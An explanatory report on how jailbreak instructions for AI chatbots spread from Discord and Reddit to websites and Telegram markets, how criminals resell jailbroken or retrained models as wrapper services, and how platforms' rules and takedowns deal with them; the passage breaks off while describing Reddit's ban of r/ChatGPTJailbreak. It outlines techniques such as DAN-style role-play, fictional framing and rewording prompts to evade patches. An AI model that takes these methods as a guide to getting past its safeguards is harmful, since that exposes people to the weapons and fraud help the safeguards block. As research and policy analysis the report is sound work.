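# How jailbreak instructions spread on messaging services, and who is responsible for limiting them

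## Jailbreak instructions and the channels that carry them

AI companies build their chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help with chemical weapons or malicious software. A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI system that makes it produce output its safeguards are meant to block. Jailbreak instructions are the text, file or guide that lets someone else repeat it. People have traded these instructions online since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, at first mainly on Reddit and the chat service Discord, and now also on Telegram and in encrypted group chats.

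### Safeguards, and what a jailbreak does to them

Safeguards are the measures that keep a model from producing harmful output. Developers build some into the model by training it to refuse, usually by rewarding the kind of answer that human raters prefer. Other safeguards are added around the model. A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Some classifiers analyze the model's internal activity instead of its text. Providers can also monitor accounts for signs of misuse and restrict sensitive capabilities to users whose identity they have checked.

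A harmful request has to get past all of these safeguards, and sometimes it does. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, traces the weakness to how such systems learn. Trained refusals and classifiers both learn from examples roughly which requests are acceptable and which are dangerous, rather than working from a complete list of forbidden sentences, so they miss some dangerous requests. A jailbreak adds text to a forbidden request so that the system treats it as acceptable.

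Jailbreaking a chatbot changes only what it does in that conversation and leaves the model unchanged, whereas jailbreaking a phone alters the phone's software. People share jailbreak instructions because anyone else who wants the same result has to enter the same text.

Extra layers of defence have helped, though unevenly. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested three external filters against jailbreaks collected from the internet, and the best cut the success rate by only nine percentage points. Defences have since improved, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reported that sophisticated attackers still succeeded about half the time within ten attempts.

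### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, while a narrow one works on only a few, perhaps a single question about one piece of code, and may not help its finder with the next question.

The standard historical example of a universal jailbreak is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, from ChatGPT's first months. It asked the chatbot to play a character who did not have to follow the usual rules. A user could attach it to almost any question, and CNAS notes that it worked on subjects as different as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and sexual content. Shen and colleagues, who gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts from December 2022 to December 2023, found the earliest copy in their data on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023. DAN and its close variants stopped spreading after October 2023, and the researchers suspect that repeated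 patches were the reason. A patch is a change the AI provider makes to the model or its classifiers to stop a known jailbreak from working.

There is no agreed threshold for calling a jailbreak "universal". In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a set of tests from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) apply the word to any jailbreak that succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. By that definition, a jailbreak that works only for explosive threats is universal, though DAN was universal in a much stronger sense.

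The same tests show how much providers now differ. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks against four leading models. They found 63 universal ones for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When experts assembled 500 more by hand, the counts rose to 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini but stayed at zero for the other two. These zeros do not rule out universal jailbreaks, because the tests left out methods that adapt to a model's replies. The team also found none for the older GPT-5.5, although the UK AI Security Institute had found one within six hours in April 2026, according to CNAS.

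### Why a jailbreak is easy to pass on

A jailbreak is typically a passage of plain language that the recipient copies and pastes into the chatbot, adding a question. An attack on ordinary software, by contrast, usually comes as code, which the recipient has to run and often has to adapt.

Jailbreak prompts are short. Those that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 555 tokens, or about 2,200 characters. A token is a word or part of a word, roughly four characters of English. Discord allows 2,000 characters in a message, or 4,000 for subscribers to its top paid tier, so an average jailbreak of 2023 fits into two ordinary messages. DAN and its variants averaged 426 tokens and would mostly have fitted into one.

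Timm and colleagues describe current jailbreaks as usually combining several techniques, some of which act on parts of the input other than the user's own message, such as the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Sharing a jailbreak of that kind may require a file or a short guide, and the recipient may need a developer's access to the model. Finding a jailbreak can take expertise or a lot of automated searching, but repeating one that someone else has found is usually still far easier.

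Rewording makes the instructions harder to stamp out. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded less than one time in ten. The team then took the most effective prompts and altered a small share of their words:

| Share of words changed | Success rate after the update |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| 1% | 52% |
| 5% | 78% |
| 10% | 86% |

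Changing one word in a hundred had little effect, but changing one in twenty undid much of the repair. Safeguards are stronger now than in 2023, but the pattern still affects how testers work. Timm and colleagues took ideas from papers, forums and chat servers and wrote fresh versions, because they expected providers to have patched the exact texts that circulate widely. The wording of a set of jailbreak instructions may therefore stop working within a short time, while the idea behind it can remain useful for longer.

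Many jailbreaks also carry over from one company's model to another's. The most effective prompts that Shen and colleagues tested, all written for ChatGPT, had success rates between 91% and 97% on four other models. Those rates overstate the jailbreaks' effect a little, because the test questions included requests for legal and financial advice, which models of the time often answered without any jailbreak. ChatGPT answered 41% of the whole set without one.

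### Who can join, and who can read

Where people post the instructions determines who sees them and what the messaging service can do about them. The size limits in the table below come from Discord's list of caps, Telegram's general FAQ, Signal's *Group chats* and WhatsApp's *Communities Now Available!* (2022). On Telegram, a "channel" is a broadcast in which only administrators post, and a "group" is a conversation among its members.

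| Kind of channel | Who can join | Who can read it | Can the service itself read it? | Usual size limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public forum (such as Reddit) | Anyone with an account | Anyone on the web | Yes | None in practice; the largest ChatGPT forum on Reddit had 2.3 million accounts in 2023 |
| Discord server | Anyone with a working invite; public directories list many servers | Members, though a server can keep some channels for selected members | Text: yes. Voice and video calls: no, with one exception | 25 million members |
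| Telegram public channel | Anyone | Anyone who finds it | Yes | None |
| Telegram private group | People with an invite link, or whom a member adds | Members | Yes | 200,000 members |
| End-to-end encrypted group (Signal, WhatsApp) | People with a group link, or whom a member adds; an administrator may have to approve | Members | No | 1,000 on Signal; 1,024 on WhatsApp |

Much of the trade in jailbreak instructions takes place in semi-public channels. Outsiders can join these by search or invitation link, but search engines do not fully index them. For example, Shen and colleagues found the six Discord servers they studied through a public directory. A private Telegram group becomes semi-public as soon as someone posts its invite link on a forum.

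A company that can read a channel does not necessarily monitor it. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Discord had 260 million monthly users as of December 2025. Volunteers from each community do most of the day-to-day moderation inside servers, but they cannot see members' direct messages or private channels that exclude them. Discord itself can read both because it holds the text in readable form.

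Telegram does not protect all chats with end-to-end encryption, though many people believe it does. Under end-to-end encryption, only the people in a conversation, and not the service, can read the messages. Telegram offers this only for calls and for "secret chats", which a user has to start deliberately and which, as Telegram's *End-to-End Encryption, Secret Chats* specifies, are one-on-one. It encrypts group and channel messages on their way to its servers and in storage, but it holds the keys. Telegram's *End-to-End Encryption FAQ*, a manual for the people who answer users' questions, acknowledges that such data is "theoretically accessible" and explains that the company splits the keys between data centres in different jurisdictions to make access difficult. USI's *The Secure Messaging App Conundrum*, a university comparison of the two apps, states explicitly that a small invite-only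 group gets no more protection than a large one.

Telegram's channels and groups are not end-to-end encrypted, but it is easy to think they are. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2022), a digital rights group, had to clarify this in one of its own posts. Telegram's assurance that all messages are "always securely encrypted" is accurate but doesn't specify who has the keys. Many users may not mind. *Telegram is not really an encrypted messaging app* (2024), a post on a cryptography blog, observes that plenty of people treat the app more as a social network than as a private messenger, and secrecy matters less to someone broadcasting to thousands of strangers.

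Since early March 2026, Discord has applied end-to-end encryption to every voice and video call except those in "stage channels", which are for broadcasts to large audiences. The company can still read text messages and has "no current plans" to change that. The Next Web's *Discord now encrypts every voice and video call by default* (2026) reported that Discord's moderation tools are among the features that depend on readable text. Jailbreak instructions are mostly text, so Discord can still read nearly all of them, though it could not see a demonstration over a shared screen in an encrypted call. Meta moved in the other direction, removing end-to-end encryption from Instagram's direct messages on 8 May 2026.

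Signal and WhatsApp encrypt group messages end to end, and Signal also keeps no record of a group's members or title. The companies therefore can't read the messages, but strangers may still be able to. Signal's *Link Up with Group Links* suggests posting a group's link on Twitter to gather interested people, and anyone who follows such a link can read what members post from then on, unless an administrator has to approve newcomers first. Groups are limited to about a thousand members, but WhatsApp organisers can reach more people by connecting several groups under one "community".

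### The channel and the model

A messaging service can limit the spread of a jailbreak with a takedown, which removes a message, an account, a channel or a whole server. This makes the instructions harder to find, but the jailbreak still works for everyone who saved a copy. The AI provider can issue a patch, which leaves the instructions where they are but stops them from working, at least until someone rewords them.

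Whether a patch is possible depends on where the model runs. A hosted model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, runs on its provider's computers. The provider can change it for all users at once, and can use classifiers and account monitoring because every request passes through its systems.

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run. Its developer can improve the next version but cannot patch copies already on other people's machines. Those copies also run without classifiers or account monitoring unless the person running the model adds them. The model still has the refusals it was trained to give, but a user with some technical skill can train those away. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that the documentation developers publish with such models generally does not report how well they resist this tampering.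 Safeguards that would survive modification exist in research, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, describes them as early-stage and technically demanding, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sees fundamental limits to how thoroughly anyone can safeguard or monitor these models.

The two categories overlap, because a company can offer an open-weight model as a hosted service. That company can add classifiers and fix its own version, but it can't fix copies run by others. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Jailbreak instructions can be less useful for open-weight models, since some of these models rarely refuse and others can be retrained to stop refusing. Dolly, an open-weight model that Databricks released in 2023, answered about 86% of Shen and colleagues'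 forbidden questions without a jailbreak.

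## How instructions travel from discovery to sale

A jailbreak usually begins with one person experimenting on a chatbot. That person shows it to a few others, who test it and reword it. Someone then posts it where more people can find it, and others copy it into a collection, a file or a guide. Some people sell it as text or as a service that applies the jailbreak for the customer. Most jailbreaks are never sold, and some skip steps.

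The fullest record of the early steps is still the 2023 collection by Shen and colleagues, who call their framework JailbreakHub. They found 1,405 jailbreaks among 15,140 prompts from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets. Of the jailbreaks, 509 came from the websites, 469 from Discord, 425 from Reddit and two from the datasets. The researchers identified jailbreaks mainly by users' own labels, such as "jailbreak" or "bypass". As a check, three people independently sorted a sample of 400 prompts and agreed on nearly all.

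The data are old, as 90% of the jailbreaks on the one website that asked users to name their target model were for GPT-3.5. They are still useful for showing how prompts moved from place to place, because later researchers have mostly counted prompts where they found them rather than tracking their spread.

### Discovery and refinement

Of the 803 accounts that Shen and colleagues found sharing jailbreaks in 2023, 632 shared only one. The researchers conclude that amateurs did most of the sharing, so nobody could be sure that a given prompt worked. Commenters often discussed whether the posted prompts worked, in effect testing one another's jailbreaks in public.

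A much smaller number kept at it. Twenty-eight accounts worked on jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average, or roughly 250 in all. The most active one, on Discord, posted 36 jailbreaks on three servers over 250 days. Its owner discussed strategy with other members and quickly moved on from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. (These figures count accounts, and one person can have several.)

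The researchers compared every pair of prompts to find out which were versions of the same jailbreak. They measured edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, and sorted similar prompts into 131 groups. More than 90% of the groups had fewer than nine prompts each. On average, the prompts in these smaller groups came from two accounts and appeared on two sources over 42 days. The larger groups averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days.

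Shen and colleagues suggest that effectiveness explains the difference, because people share and adapt prompts that work, while the rest soon disappear. That is plausible, but a prompt that happened to get a lot of attention early would also attract more variants, whether or not it worked better.

Refinement made the prompts longer. Their average length rose over 2023 and peaked in June, September and November, when OpenAI released versions of ChatGPT with stronger safeguards. Users seem to have added text to get around each update. But longer prompts are not necessarily more sophisticated. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analysed over 2 million real conversations from dedicated jailbreaking communities and general-purpose chatbots. Jailbreak attempts were not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations, as measured by features such as the variety of the vocabulary and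 how far a computer could compress the text.

The two results are compatible, since a prompt can grow through repetition. The original DAN prompt, for instance, repeatedly included the claim that the rules did not apply to the chatbot's character. If people refine prompts largely by trial and error with ordinary language, many can take part, which fits the large number of one-time contributors in the 2023 data.

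### From a small group to the open web

In 2023, new jailbreaks generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord. The DAN jailbreak took about a month to spread from its first Reddit forum to others and to Discord. Groups of prompts tended to reach websites last, on average 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord.

Jailbreaks that started on Discord took longer to spread to other platforms. One group of prompts, which the researchers labelled "Anarchy", first appeared there in early April 2023. It took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues read the comments on Discord and found that the delay may have been deliberate, since members had asked one another to avoid detection by keeping the prompts off public platforms.

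The group of prompts reached Reddit in late August, and its last recorded prompt dates from 9 September. An AI provider that watched only Reddit would have learned of these prompts more than four months after the Discord members did. However, this is a single case from servers that the researchers found through a public directory, and members of less visible servers may be better at keeping such prompts secret.

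The 23-day average also fits the first part of the year better than the last. Until August 2023, Discord and Reddit together supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks. From September, the websites supplied more than 75%, and two of the large groups that emerged after May appeared only on a single website. The researchers found no earlier posts of those jailbreaks anywhere else they looked, so there was no lag.

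Shen and colleagues connect this shift to websites where users had begun to bundle a jailbreak with a model, so that visitors could ask questions without copying anything. Forums and chat servers then became places to advertise the bundles. Many services that criminals sell today work similarly.

### What each platform is for

Discord was still prominent two years later. Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *PrompTrend*, describe an automated system that searched Reddit, Discord, GitHub (a site for sharing code), X and several security forums from January to May 2025. After removing near-duplicates, they had 198 jailbreak prompts and similar attacks:

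| Where the system collected the prompt | Number | Share | Success rate in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 | 42.9% | 2.8% |
| Reddit | 62 | 31.3% | 2.1% |
| GitHub | 36 | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Security forums | 15 | 7.6% | 1.7% |

X supplied none of the 198. Gasmi and colleagues describe the 42.9% as jailbreaks "first seen" on Discord, and they portray Discord as the place where communities develop jailbreaks that later move elsewhere. Their data can't confirm this because the study took a single snapshot, although the system can in principle follow a prompt over time. The paper's diagram of a jailbreak passing from one platform to the next is an invented example. The figures show where the prompts were when the system collected them, and they depend on which servers and forums the researchers chose to watch.

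The success rates come from tests on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, all now superseded. The team tried each prompt in 71 altered versions, such as paraphrases, translations and encodings. Prompts from Discord were the most successful overall, which the researchers attribute to members working on them together in real time, though they acknowledge that the differences between platforms are small.

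The kind of jailbreak did differ by platform. About half of the Discord prompts relied on psychological manipulation, such as emotional appeals, while two-thirds of those from GitHub were technical. The Discord prompts worked better on Anthropic's models (3.9%) than on OpenAI's (1.6%), while the GitHub prompts worked better on OpenAI's (1.8%) than on Anthropic's (0.9%). Only about 17% of the alterations had meaningful success against both companies' models. In 2023, the best ChatGPT jailbreaks also worked on four other models more than 90% of the time. The two tests are too different for an exact comparison, but they suggest that by 2025 a set of jailbreak instructions was less likely to work across models.

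Open Measures, a company that tracks harmful activity on fringe sites, gave a broader account of the platforms in a 2026 report on jailbreaking. Its author, Ryan Aliapoulios, described the findings in IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*. Aliapoulios said jailbreaking used to be a niche interest but has become "a cross-platform ecosystem that has its own division of labor". People come across jailbreaks and tools on 4chan, an anonymous message board, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. They promote them on X, where posts often link to Discord. Aliapoulios called this last point more a subjective interpretation than a finding from data.

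The account of Discord agrees with what Shen and colleagues saw in 2023. There is less evidence to compare with the accounts of 4chan and Telegram, because neither Shen's team nor Gasmi's collected anything from those platforms. The platforms' roles also overlap. In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, Stevens reports that the security company Bitsight found jailbreak activity between July 2025 and July 2026 on forums, GitHub and Telegram, in direct messages and in marketplace-style conversations. It seems safer to treat these roles as what each platform is mostly used for than as a route that every jailbreak follows.

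Criminals are certainly very interested in jailbreaks. The Russian security company BI.ZONE analysed more than 7,400 posts about AI on underground sites and reported in *Dark AI* (2026) that over 77% concerned ways around the restrictions of public models. That figure measures how much people talk about jailbreaks, which may have little to do with how many working ones they have.

### Packaging

Some jailbreaks circulate as a package of files and explanations instead of a single prompt. *Flash Report*, a bulletin from the threat-intelligence company ZeroFox, describes an example from June 2026. One day after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a user of a Russian-language criminal forum claimed to have bypassed the model's restrictions on information-security topics. The user posted a demonstration, the complete jailbreak file and explanatory materials, with no visible period of refinement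 beforehand.

ZeroFox does not report testing the file. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 a month later and found no universal jailbreak, but its tests were not exhaustive, and Anthropic could have patched the jailbreak in the meantime.

Instructions are also commonly shared as lists of links. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* describes dozens of guides that circulated on one 4chan board in the summer of 2026. These guides covered image-generating models that people run on their own computers rather than jailbreaks for hosted chatbots, but jailbreak instructions could easily take the same form. Most consisted of links to tools, directions for using them offline and collections of small add-on files that adapt a model to a particular purpose. Links in the board's wider discussion of image generation led most often to code repositories, research papers,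 model downloads and sites that host text or files anonymously.

A guide like this contains little that looks harmful. According to Open Measures, the guides rarely mentioned making sexual images of real people without their consent, but users who wanted to make such images regularly replied. The content is also spread across several other companies' sites, where it remains if the original post disappears.

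### What sellers offer

Telegram appears to be the main place for advertising. Flashpoint's *AI Threat Report*, a monthly survey of illicit communities, found 13.6 million posts advertising AI services on Telegram in one month, more than twice as many as the month before. That figure covers all AI services, not only jailbreaks, and probably includes many repeated advertisements.

The simplest product is the text of a jailbreak. ZeroFox relays a forum user's statement that cheap jailbreak prompts are on sale through Telegram channels and bots, but it quotes no prices. A Telegram bot is an automated account that replies to messages, so it can take an order and deliver the text while the seller is offline. On 8 June 2026, one Telegram user claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly all major models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and the latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. The seller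 would probably need several different jailbreaks to cover all these models, because the alterations that Gasmi and colleagues tested rarely worked on both companies' models. ZeroFox found no Telegram offers for Fable 5 in the week after its release.

A buyer can repost jailbreak instructions for free, and the instructions lose their value as soon as the AI company patches the jailbreak. A seller can instead sell access to a jailbroken model through a website or bot, which sends the customer's question to the AI company's model together with the jailbreak and returns the answer. People in the trade call this service a wrapper. The customer never sees the instructions and so can't repost them, and the seller can replace them when they stop working.

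Rapid7, another security company, says criminal chatbots have moved in this direction. Tools like FraudGPT, one of the best known, are now mostly simple wrappers around jailbroken commercial models. The change was already visible in 2025, when the security company Cato Networks examined new versions of WormGPT, a criminal chatbot that had reportedly shut down in 2023. Its researchers concluded that the sellers had adapted existing models instead of building their own, according to The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025*. Hackread's *WormGPT Makes a Comeback Using Jailbroken Grok and Mixtral Models* reports that the sellers used xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral and offered the new versions on Telegram.

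A more recent example is Kriminal, a subscription service that advertises an AI with no filters. In *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, the security company ThreatDown reports finding it on the ordinary web, indexed by Google, with five pricing options starting at $12.99 a month. Kriminal presents itself as its own AI, but ThreatDown traced its main abilities to Grok.

The evidence for the connection to Grok is fairly good. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* reports that the researchers found it in the service's code, and that the chatbot also named Grok when they questioned it. A chatbot's statements about its own origin are weak evidence by themselves, so the code matters more. The code also lists Anthropic's Claude for tasks involving long texts, but the chatbot did not confirm this, and the code does not show how Kriminal obtained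 access. SiliconANGLE points out that Grok's terms of use prohibit jailbreaking and the resale of its output. xAI has not said publicly whether it has acted against the accounts involved.

Jailbreaks can also pass from a paid product back into general circulation. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* that a Russian-speaking hacker had built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. ("Pentest" is short for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission.) Days later, Antipov (2026) reported in *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* that other cybercriminals had begun testing and sharing the method.

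Some sellers offer access to a model without a jailbreak. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes offers of shared accounts and API keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. An API key is a code that lets a program use a model, with the use billed to the key's owner. The buyer of a key still faces the model's refusals and classifiers. But the provider sees the key owner's account, which makes it harder to identify the buyer or to keep out someone it has already banned. These sellers can build on an established trade in stolen accounts. Open Measures' *In 2026, New Threats Are Emerging on 6 Platforms* found that activity matching its search terms had grown fourfold in a year in the Telegram channels it follows for brokers of such accounts.

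Finally, a seller can avoid jailbreaks altogether by offering an open-weight model that someone has retrained not to refuse. Luciferus, which Sophos discovered on a hacking forum in August 2026, appears to be such a service. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that its advertisement presents it as an alternative to jailbreaking the well-known chatbots. The service appeals to buyers because patches to ChatGPT or Claude do not affect it. The forum post lists subscriptions at $35, $55 and $75 a month, while the service's website lists three at $22 to $47, and Sophos could not explain the difference. Buyers can also order a private model trained on their own data.

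Researchers have checked only some of what these sellers claim:

| Offer | What the seller or poster claims | What researchers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks for nearly all major models, on Telegram (June 2026) | That the jailbreaks exist and work | Nothing reported; ZeroFox describes only the offer |
| Jailbreak file for Claude Fable 5, on a forum (June 2026) | That it gets past restrictions on information-security topics | Nothing reported beyond the poster's own demonstration |
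| Luciferus (August 2026) | An original model with 120 billion parameters that answers without moral restrictions | Sophos asked for one simple piece of malware and received code, which it did not run. It could not verify the size of the model and believes, with low confidence, that it is a version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen |
| Kriminal (2026) | An AI of its own that answers everything | ThreatDown examined the code and questioned the chatbot; both pointed to Grok |

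The checks on Luciferus and Kriminal show more about what the products are than how well they work. One successful request shows that Luciferus will answer at least some questions that mainstream chatbots refuse, but not how often it does so or whether the code runs. Sophos notes that many of criminals' claims about AI remain unvalidated, and Stevens recalls that the jailbreak prompts that circulated early on often did not work.

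Most buyers of FraudGPT, according to Rapid7, use it to design imitation login pages, collect information about targets and write convincing scam messages, rather than to create complex malware. For these tasks, buyers may find the time saved and the good grammar worth the price, even if the model fails at anything difficult.

### Extremist groups

Extremists also use jailbreaks, though there is much less public evidence about them than about ordinary cybercriminals. *Say it's only fictional* (Molas and Lopes, 2024), a report from the think tank International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, covers how the far right jailbreaks AI systems and what can be done about it. The title refers to one of the oldest approaches, in which the user presents a forbidden request as part of a story.

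Jailbreaks could also reach violent groups through people who belong to criminal ones. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) describes an overlap between violent extremists and cybercriminals in a loose set of online networks known as the Com. GNET believes AI techniques can pass between the two groups through people who belong to both. Extremist and criminal material already circulates together. On 4 March 2026, someone shared a compilation in an extremist Telegram channel that combined instructions for bombs and mass shootings with instructions for extortion and for attacks that overload websites. Such channels therefore distribute the kind of guides that could include jailbreak instructions, though this example is not evidence that they teach jailbreaks.

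Jailbreaks in extremist channels are a concern because extremists who want to cause mass casualties have generally lacked the ability more than the motive, as Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*. Such a person would not need a universal jailbreak, since a narrow one that got a model to explain the one step they did not understand could be enough. The number of jailbreaks in these channels would therefore be a poor guide to the danger even if researchers could count them.

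### What researchers cannot see

None of these studies sampled end-to-end encrypted groups. Shen and colleagues used only sources that anyone could find. Gasmi and colleagues covered only public, English-language sources and acknowledge that more sophisticated jailbreaks may circulate in private channels or other languages.

They also offer weak evidence for this. No prompt in the collection scored above 47 on their 100-point risk scale, and they suggest that people keep the most dangerous ones private. However, a third of each score depended on how much attention the prompt had received in its community, so a dangerous jailbreak that only a few people knew about would have lost points even if the system had found it.

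Security companies see somewhat more of what happens in private. ZeroFox has direct access to some criminals and groups through covert channels, and Bitsight's findings include direct messages. The companies do not explain how they choose which private conversations to follow, so their reports can show that something happens but not how common it is.

In one month, Flashpoint found 13.6 million advertising posts on Telegram and 27,448 on Signal, a ratio of about 500 to one. Sellers have good reason to prefer Telegram, where a channel can reach far more people than a Signal group. But researchers can also search Telegram's public channels freely, while they can read a Signal group's posts only if they join it or a member passes them on. The ratio reflects both sellers' preference and researchers' access, and there is no way to tell how much each contributes.

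The same difficulty affects the measured delays. Shen and colleagues could calculate that a group of prompts took 142 days to travel from Discord to Reddit because the prompts eventually arrived and the researchers could read the server where they started. If members of an encrypted group share a jailbreak and it leaks a year later, researchers will record the leak as its first appearance, and if it never leaks, they will not record it. The 23-day average therefore probably underestimates how long jailbreaks circulate before outsiders notice them.

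## How messaging services remove channels, and what returns

Discord, Telegram, Reddit and X can read the text in their public and semi-public channels, so they can remove jailbreak instructions if they find them and have a rule that applies. Both conditions are difficult to meet in practice, and a community that loses its channel can usually open another.

### From report to removal

A takedown starts with a report or an automated flag. Under Discord's *Community Guidelines* (2025), in force since 29 September 2025, the company's Trust & Safety team reviews reports from users, moderators and trusted outside partners, and acts on violations it finds itself.

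A long time can pass before anyone reports jailbreak instructions. Most people who see a post in a jailbreak server joined to get such posts, and outsiders who might object rarely see it. The "Anarchy" prompts, for instance, took more than four months to reach Reddit.

Automated detection could help, but it usually targets other kinds of content. X's *California Terms of Service Report*, which covers the second half of 2024, describes software that flags posts and either acts on them by itself or passes them to a person. For new kinds of violation, X relies on heuristics, simple rules that check for typical words. These rules work poorly on jailbreaks, because most jailbreaks are written in ordinary language. A filter for the word "jailbreak" would also catch news reports, research and advice about jailbreaking phones.

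A language model may moderate better than keyword matching. In August 2026, Reddit opened a tool called Rules Hub to all newly created communities, after testing it in more than 700. Loupia (2026) explains in *Reddit lance un hub IA pour aider les modérateurs* that Reddit's older tool matched keywords, while the new one uses a language model to interpret the intention behind a rule. But the tool helps moderators enforce their own community's rules, and the moderators of a jailbreak forum are unlikely to prohibit jailbreaks.

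A reviewer then has to decide which rule the post breaks. A prompt like DAN contains no malware or threat, and often no dangerous subject, because each user adds the forbidden question later. Universal jailbreaks like this are more useful to an attacker than a narrow one that mentions explosives, but they can be harder to match to a rule.

The post also has to wait while moderators review others. According to TorrentFreak, a news site that covers copyright, Reddit users shared more than 2.2 billion posts and comments in the second half of 2025, and moderators and administrators removed over 150 million of them, or about 7%. Even reports that follow an established legal procedure often fail. Copyright owners reported 425,471 items to Reddit in those six months, and Reddit removed 51% of them.

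Services also treat some harms as more urgent than others. When X revised its account of automated enforcement in the UK in January 2026, most of the changes concerned child protection, according to Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*. This focus probably makes jailbreak text a lower priority.

Once a reviewer has found a violation, removal can be quick, but deciding how much to remove is harder. Discord can warn a user, delete a message, suspend an account or permanently remove a whole server. Deleting one message leaves the community intact, while removing the server also ends any harmless conversations in it. On Telegram, someone who joins a channel can read everything posted there before, unless an administrator has deleted it, so removing the channel takes away its past posts as well as the place where its members talk.

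The owner may then appeal, which matters most when the service has made a mistake, as happens in large clean-ups. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) reported that in late June 2025 Telegram blocked at least ten channels for investigations based on publicly available information, all with "OSINT" (open-source intelligence) in their names. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Telegram searched by name. A similar search for "jailbreak" would also catch security researchers, who would lose their channels while they appealed.

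Finally, the community may return. Discord forbids people from getting around a permanent ban by creating new accounts or communities or by using existing ones. To enforce this, the company has to recognise that a server with a new name belongs to the same people. If it does not, the process starts again when someone reports the server.

There appear to be no public figures for how long each of these steps takes when the post is a jailbreak.

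### Which rule a jailbreak prompt breaks

Of the four services, only X has a rule that mentions jailbreaking by name, and that rule is narrower than it first appears.

| Service | What its rules cover explicitly | What else might apply to jailbreak instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Discord | Prompts for creating media that depict child sexual abuse | Rules on compromising the security of a system, on instructions for fraud and on tools that facilitate illegal behaviour |
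| Reddit | No known rule on jailbreaks | Rule 8, on interfering with the normal use of Reddit |
| Telegram | No known rule on jailbreaks | General terms on scams and illegal activity |
| X | Attempts to bypass the platform's controls, including by "jailbreaking" | General rules on illegal content |

Discord has come closest to a rule about the instructions themselves. Its ban on child sexual abuse material extends to "technical commands or prompts" for producing it, so a reviewer can remove such a prompt even if nobody has used it. No other part of the guidelines treats prompts this way. The security rule forbids activities that could compromise "an account, network, or system", and its examples are phishing, malware and attacks that flood a target with traffic. A jailbreak does nothing of that kind to the AI provider's computers, so the rule doesn't clearly cover it.

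Discord's guidelines forbid sharing or selling cheats and hacks for games, under the heading of intellectual property and other rights. Discord could write a similar rule for AI systems. For now, it reserves the right to act against anything that violates the "spirit" of the guidelines when a new harm appears. Reviewers can use this provision to remove a jailbreak server, but they are not required to, and members can learn little from it about what the company will tolerate.

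X changed its terms on 15 January 2026. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* reports that the new terms prohibit attempts to bypass platform controls through "jailbreaking" or "prompt engineering or injection". (Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads.) The 2024 terms had no such clause. X's summary, *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), mentions only "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services".

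Reports that X now forbids jailbreaking are therefore correct, but the clause protects X's own platform. It covers a user who jailbreaks Grok, the chatbot built into X. It does not clearly cover a user who posts a jailbreak for ChatGPT or Claude, or who advertises a Discord server where people can find one. Researchers have mostly described promotion of that kind on X. The company revised its terms again on 9 October 2026, and its summary of that revision, *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), lists no change to the jailbreaking clause.

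Telegram's terms have long barred scams and activities that are illegal in most countries. A seller who offers a jailbreak for writing scam messages might break these terms, but someone who posts the same text for free, with no stated purpose, probably does not. The terms also have a clause about AI, which prohibits people from collecting Telegram's data for use in AI, as Open Terms Archive's *Memos* (2026) recorded in February, but does not address jailbreaks.

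### The ban of r/ChatGPTJailbreak

The best-known removal of a jailbreak community came in December 2025, when Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum with more than 229,000 users. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, reported that the notice on the forum's page cited a violation of Rule 8, and that a user on X said the community had received no warning.

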